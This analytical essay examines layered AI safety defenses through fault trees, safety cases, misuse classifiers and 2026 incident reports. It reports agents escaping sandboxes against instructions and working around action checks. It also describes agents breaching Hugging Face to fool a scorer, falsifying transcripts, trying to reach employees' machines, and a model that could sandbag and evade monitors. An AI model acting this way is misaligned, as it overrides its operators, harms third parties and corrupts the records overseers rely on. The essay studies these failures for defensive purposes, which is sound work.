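Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, apply similar reasoning to global defenses. They ask whether AI systems that do what their owners intend could protect people from another AI system trying to take over. They recommend layered defenses based on the Swiss cheese model, including better cybersecurity, surveillance for new pathogens, checks on AI systems before release, and tools that help officials make decisions in a crisis.

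According to the single domain theorem, the entire defense fails if an attacker can win in one domain and winning there is sufficient for takeover. The theorem is true by definition, because it puts an OR gate above the domains. Whether it matters depends on whether there really is a domain where winning is sufficient.

Suppose there are six domains, and the defense holds in each with an independent probability of 0.9. With these same defenses, the attacker's probability of success is 0.47 if it needs to win in only one domain, 0.11 if it needs two, and one in a million if it needs all six.

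Otto and SammyDMartin think attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity, though they call these estimates speculative. They think attackers also have an advantage because a defensive AI system would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could hack into computers and pay people with stolen money. A private security firm's AI, for example, might have few legal ways to act outside its clients' networks. But defenders can openly use money, staff and the help of the authorities.

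Winning in a single domain may be harder than it sounds. In one example, an AI system escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do so again. Defenders could stop the plan at any of these steps, so the steps form an AND gate inside one branch of the tree. Success in one domain may also be useless without success in another. A pathogen that killed most people could leave an AI system with nobody to run its power stations, unless it already had robots to run them.

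It is also unclear how much weight to give the common argument that attackers need only one success. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. If success in one domain is enough for takeover, a defender's advantage elsewhere can't make up for a weakness there, so averaging across domains would be misleading.

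Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate the case for layers with an invented logistics system called LogiCore-7. It passes its alignment tests despite a hidden goal of increasing its own control, and its developers release it under commercial pressure. It then copies parts of itself onto other computers. A cybersecurity monitor detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor flags how much computing power the system uses to copy itself. People combine the two warnings and isolate the system in time. The story shows how later layers could make up for a failed test, but the monitors succeed only because the system leaves traces well before it is ready to take over.

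### Candidates for single points of failure

In the worked example, monitoring and containment can still prevent harm if the system has the wrong goals, so specifying the right goal is not a single point of failure. But a system with the wrong goals may try to defeat the other layers, and their failures would then depend on its goals. Suppose monitoring misses half of the system's deliberate attempts, and containment then fails 60% of the time. Wrong goals would lead to harm 30% of the time, compared with 1% when the other layers fail only by accident. If the system could always defeat both layers, wrong goals alone would be enough to cause harm.

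One argument against treating an AI system's goals as a single point of failure is that containment might hold even if the system is trying to escape. Another is that a developer may not have to specify everything people want. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists several narrower properties that could make a system safe, such as following its developer's rules, answering truthfully, behaving like a trustworthy person or having no goals of its own. A developer who can't fully describe human values might still be able to train a system to have one of these properties.

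Any such property has to carry over from training to new situations. Dung and Mai found that only one of seven alignment techniques would still work if this generalization failed, so generalization is another candidate for a single point of failure. An unfamiliar situation could also affect several trained models at once. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that is tested only on tasks people can grade but, after its release, has to design long protein sequences that nobody can interpret. The new task might make the system behave unexpectedly and cause errors in the models that monitor it, so two layers would fail for the same reason.

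Developers can reduce this danger by expanding a system's use in stages. Suppose harm requires three models to misbehave at once, and each misbehaves independently 1% of the time. All three would then misbehave together one time in a million. If a new stage raises each model's rate to 10%, the joint rate is still only one in a thousand, and the developer can see the individual failures increasing and stop. But Clymer and colleagues point out that this gives no warning of failures that happen together. For example, a system that behaved well until it had a real chance to succeed in causing harm would pass every earlier stage.

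Some layers don't depend on generalization. A computer without network hardware stays offline no matter how strangely the model on it behaves. But most intellectual work requires contact with the outside world, so Clymer and colleagues think isolated systems could not automate even half of it.

Security of the weights is a strong candidate for a single point of failure because many other safeguards depend on it. A thief can run a model without its monitors, or retrain it until it no longer behaves well. But theft would not make a model dangerous if it were too weak to cause a catastrophe in anyone's hands. A thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, and would have to use it harmfully or carelessly.

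Whether theft counts as a single point of failure also depends on how finely the analyst divides it up. If a thief has to get past access controls and then a limit on how much data can leave the building, theft requires two failures. If these are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the chance of theft is still 0.01. The analyst may instead find a new single point of failure in the more detailed tree, such as an employee who can bypass both controls.

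Nearly every layer depends on the developer's willingness to use its safeguards, because the developer operates most of them and can switch them off, as the operators did at Chernobyl. The developer also decides what happens after a safeguard works. If a monitor catches an AI system trying to escape, a developer reluctant to lose a profitable product may keep the system running, which gives the system more chances to succeed.

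In the simplest tree, a developer's unwillingness leads to harm only if its system also has bad goals or someone misuses it. But commercial pressure could cause two of these failures at once, by making the developer rush its training and neglect its monitors. Regulators can act as another layer. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors keep checking a system's safety after its release, and that regulators withdraw approval if it is no longer safe. This makes up for an unwilling developer only if the auditors can get information without the developer's cooperation and the regulator is willing to use its powers.

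### Which safety arguments can back one another up

A safety case shows this structure in terms of what has to go right, because it breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims. Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument that a developer could use, and illustrate them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. (The robber is an infant.)
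- Control: the system could not cause one under the restrictions its developer has imposed. (The robber is in jail.)
- Trustworthiness: the system would not cause one even if it could. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe. (The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety.)

If either of two claims, A and B, is enough to make the system safe, the probability that at least one is true is

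P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A | not B)) × (1 − P(B))

where P(A | not B) is the probability that A is true if B is false. The value of a backup depends on this conditional probability, so it isn't enough to ask how convincing the backup would be by itself.

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, and wants a second argument in case this is wrong. The inability argument relies on a red team, a group of testers who look for ways the system could cause harm. If the testers missed one, they may also have missed it when they tested the control measures, so the control argument might then have only a 40% chance of being right. The probability that at least one argument is right would be 88%. An argument that the system is trustworthy does not need a complete list of dangerous strategies. If it still had a 90% chance of being right when the inability argument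 was wrong, the combined probability would be 98%.

The table shows the main assumptions the four types share. Fine-tuning here means training a model further on a dangerous task to see whether it can do that task.

| Assumption | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals the weights | Not needed at the outset | Needed | Needed | Needed for the adviser |
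| The red team finds the dangerous strategies | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fine-tuning reveals what the system can do | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Good behavior carries over to new situations | Not needed | Needed for AI monitors | Needed | Needed for the adviser |

Control and trustworthiness arguments make the best pair, since the first assumes that the system will try its best to cause harm, and the second assumes that it could succeed. But both fail if someone steals the weights. They also overlap if the monitor is an AI model, because the developer then has to show that the monitor is trustworthy.

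Deferring to an AI adviser adds little protection if the adviser and the system were trained similarly. Clymer and colleagues propose requiring several advisers to agree, but this helps only if the advisers don't all make the same mistake or cooperate in a deception.

Deliberate deception could undermine all four types of safety argument at once. A system that hid its abilities during testing would make the inability and control arguments look stronger than they were. The same system might behave well only until it had an opportunity to misbehave, and a deceptive AI adviser might vouch for it. Fine-tuning can expose some hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues warn that an advanced system might be able to resist it.

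Clymer and colleagues examine a system in which an agent and the models monitoring it would all have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. A user might find a message that both corrupts the agent and disables the monitors. Someone might have planted a hidden trigger in all the models during training, or the models might have learned the same mistakes from similar data. Any of these could be a single point of failure for the whole system. Developers can train each monitor on different data and then measure whether their mistakes still coincide, but Clymer and colleagues remain doubtful about this arrangement because the agent and its monitors see so many of the same inputs.

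Some backups also disappear as AI becomes more capable. Clymer and colleagues summarize the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's security rules by saying that a system is probably safe if it can't copy itself and survive on the internet, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors it well enough. While the system is too weak to copy itself, a failure of security or monitoring is tolerable. Once it can, both have to work, so they become two components in series. If security holds with probability 0.99 and monitoring with probability 0.9, the system is safe with probability of about 0.89. Clymer and colleagues expect inability to be the first safety argument that developers can no longer make, and say that strong trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research.

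A safety case can also omit a threat, and its evaluators may not notice. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, the official review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators consider both kinds of case, with independent experts writing the risk case.

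## How layered safeguards on AI systems have performed

AI companies have used layered safeguards long enough to produce some evidence about how well they work. The clearest figures are about misuse, where a person tries to get dangerous help from a model. Evidence about AI agents, which use computer tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, comes mostly from incidents in 2026.

### Filters against misuse

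*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that developers usually combine: an input filter that screens the user's request, training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon gets them only if all three layers fail, so for that person the layers are in parallel. They are in series for someone with a harmless question, because any one of them can wrongly block the answer. If each layer wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the three would block about 3%. Each added filter therefore has to block very few harmless requests, or users will stop tolerating it.

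*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each filter is a model that classifies text as harmful or permitted. The output classifier stops many universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. The input classifier can block attempts to get around the output classifier. But both learn from artificial examples based on the same written rules, or "constitution", so a kind of harm that the rules left out might get past both.

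The next version made the filters less separate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that earlier systems had weaknesses because they examined outputs in isolation, and it introduces a classifier that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Some answers look harmless without the question, and two filters that each examine half of an exchange can both miss the harm. In this case, one filter that examines both halves may protect more than two separate ones.

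Perez and Sharma also screen all traffic with classifiers that use little compute, and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. Together with their other changes, this cuts compute to a fortieth of what their baseline classifier uses. The system refuses 0.05% of exchanges in production.

For catching attacks, the two stages work in series rather than as layers, because an attack gets through if either stage passes it. Suppose the first stage, which uses less compute, catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives. Together they catch about 94%, slightly less than the second stage might catch by itself. Using two stages benefits harmless users by reducing mistaken refusals. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second rejects 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

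In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result, but an attack that worked on only seven questions would not have counted. If every hour of testing is equally likely to produce a success, zero successes in 1,700 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one success every 570 hours.

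The result also depends on the attacker. McKenzie and colleagues, writing for the research organization FAR.AI, found that attacks designed for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time against a test system, compared with 0% for ordinary attacks.

Automation can make attackers stronger too. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the company's bug bounties, which reward outsiders who find them. Across eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. These figures rank the attacks against one another, so they don't show how often either kind fully succeeded. They suggest that a safeguard's record against people can overstate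 its strength against automated attacks. Anthropic can use the same system to find gaps before an attacker does.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September, OpenAI can make Astra refuse more readily with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. One safeguard then strengthens another, but only against flagged users.

### A model that kept trying

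Misuse filters mainly check what a model writes, but an agent can also do harm through its actions, and it may take thousands of them in one task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods behaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not revealed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task was a public benchmark whose instructions were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly.

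Earlier models had given up at this point. The sandbox may have had the weakness all along, but no model had been persistent enough to find it. The models' tendency to give up had in effect been an unplanned layer of protection, and OpenAI removed it by training a more persistent model.

In another case, a safeguard that checked individual actions blocked the model. The model then tried to work around the check with steps that each looked acceptable, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards around defense in depth. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, gave users more control over sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

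OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these incidents. The model also doesn't always misbehave again when someone recreates the situation. In one of the low-severity cases, the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

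### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. On the same day, it found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach took place between July 11 and 13.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

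Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

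The table shows which of OpenAI's safeguards were running.

| Safeguard | During the breach | What OpenAI reported afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cyber activity | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Would have flagged the work as unsafe |
| Instructions and software used in its products | Not used | Can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
| Review of risky actions by a second model | Not used | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested |
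| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running on these evaluations | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Separation of the agents | In place | Agents found ways to communicate |
| Sandbox and network limits | In place | Agents got past them through previously unknown flaws |
| Cybersecurity alerts | In place | Led to an investigation on July 19 |

OpenAI left some protections off because an evaluation with the classifiers running would underestimate what a model can do. But this left isolation as the main barrier around models whose task was to break into software.

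Keeping the agents apart was an important layer. Suppose an agent needs to find three separate flaws to reach the outside world, and has an independent 1% chance of finding each. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them finds all three is about 0.12%. If they share everything they find, the group's chance of finding all three is above 99.99%. The real odds are unknown, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

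Training gave uneven protection. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and left, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another told it to. With so many agents, it may not be enough for most of them to behave well. Reducing the 700 attackers a hundredfold would still have left about seven, though so few might never have organized an attack.

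The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that the team saw no successful changes to the original source of the transcripts, and that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A more successful forgery could have misled both a monitor and the investigators, because they rely on the same records.

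### From the first warning to the repair

OpenAI had warnings well before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

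On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service that many evaluations shared. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. But the response leaders did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board and reached the internet through a different flaw.

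The message board was a latent failure in Reason's sense, and it remained after the repair. Some people at OpenAI knew that the layer had failed, but the information didn't reach those who could have acted on it.

Detection and response work in series. If a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and staff stop half of those, the two together prevent only 45%. OpenAI says the monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, but that warning would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity by default, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

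Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, an alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The activity revealed by the alert had not contributed to the breach, so OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role if the agents had stopped on July 13.

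OpenAI then shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack and closely related models, and removed the service the agents had exploited from that research environment. It also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. High-risk code must now run behind two separate layers of network isolation. OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the breach.

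The technical report applies weakest-link reasoning when it warns that agents may find a single mistake in an otherwise perfect configuration. It then recommends defense in depth, with several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective.

OpenAI also plans to have its own models search continuously for weaknesses. A tester that resembles the attacker should find many of the flaws the attacker would find. But a misaligned tester could leave a flaw out of its report to exploit later, so this layer depends partly on the alignment training it is supposed to back up.

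### Better behavior that is harder to check

During the breach, agents often wrote that they were attacking a real company, so OpenAI thinks its monitors would have detected the attack. Such monitoring becomes less useful if models stop revealing their plans in their written reasoning.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes while reasoning, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It notes that the findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring.

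OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The two changes could cancel out. If a model misbehaves half as often but its monitor misses 20% of the misbehavior instead of 10%, the same amount goes undetected.

The number of flags may also be misleading. If flags depend partly on what a model reveals in its reasoning, a model that reveals less will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better. OpenAI has other evidence for the improvement, including tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized task. It calls alignment the primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, and concludes that researchers need ways to check alignment besides reading a model's reasoning.

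Outside observers are more worried about the future of this kind of monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that in a year it very probably won't be able to do its present job. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared OpenAI's use of the design would encourage other companies to take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industrywide standard. If all developers adopted such a design for its performance, they would all weaken the same layer of protection.

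These changes make it harder to write a convincing safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. The safeguards around OpenAI's products could therefore support a safety case for its customers' use, but not for the July evaluations, where many of them weren't running. A case for those evaluations would have had to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. If Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, for example, the case has to rely more on alignment training and containment.

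### Failure together, or damage contained

The July breach was arguably a case of layers failing together. OpenAI's practice was to run evaluations without its usual protections, which removed several layers at once. A single shared service then gave the agents a way to communicate, a route to the internet and a path to administrator access. In a fault tree, that service would appear under several gates, like the shared servers in the earlier worked example. It was nearly a single point of failure, even though the environment nominally had several protections.

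Others may think that later layers limited the damage. Hugging Face detected the attack and replaced credentials. OpenAI's alert led to a shutdown within about a day, and the company says its customers' data was unaffected. Some of the agents' attempts to get wider access to Hugging Face's systems also failed. OpenAI then fixed weaknesses that it might otherwise have discovered only with a more dangerous model.

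This more hopeful reading should allow for some luck. Activity on the message board peaked on July 11 and fell sharply by the end of July 13. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, and there is no evidence that a safeguard ended them. The agents also wanted a good score and showed little interest in escaping for good. A system that did want to escape would have had eight days between the start of the breach and the alert on July 19.

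Hugging Face's own defenses were probably the most independent layer, because a different company ran them. OpenAI's choice to leave its monitors off did not affect Hugging Face's monitoring. Still, these defenses detected the attack but did not prevent it.

The evidence therefore favors pessimism about preventing failures with layered safeguards, but optimism about correcting them afterward. How much correction helps depends on whether the harm can be undone. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once copies were running on computers around the world.

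### Missing evidence

Developers rarely disclose the attacks that their safeguards stop, so outsiders can't calculate how often the layers fail together. The July breach might have been one failure in ten serious attempts or one in ten thousand. The record also omits undiscovered incidents.

Most of the evidence about the safeguards also comes from the companies that built them. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation, and the two groups did not check OpenAI's claims about it. OpenAI used its findings about the incident to help its monitors recognize such behavior, and then estimated what its monitoring would have caught. Its claim that staff would have had more than a day's warning is about its August monitoring, so the early July version might have done worse. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigations of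 such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would address the root causes.

None of these incidents tested safeguards against a system far beyond human ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found flaws nobody had known about, but they also got in one another's way and misunderstood their own test. Most of them already had the answers, and OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found them, so the attack could not have improved their scores.
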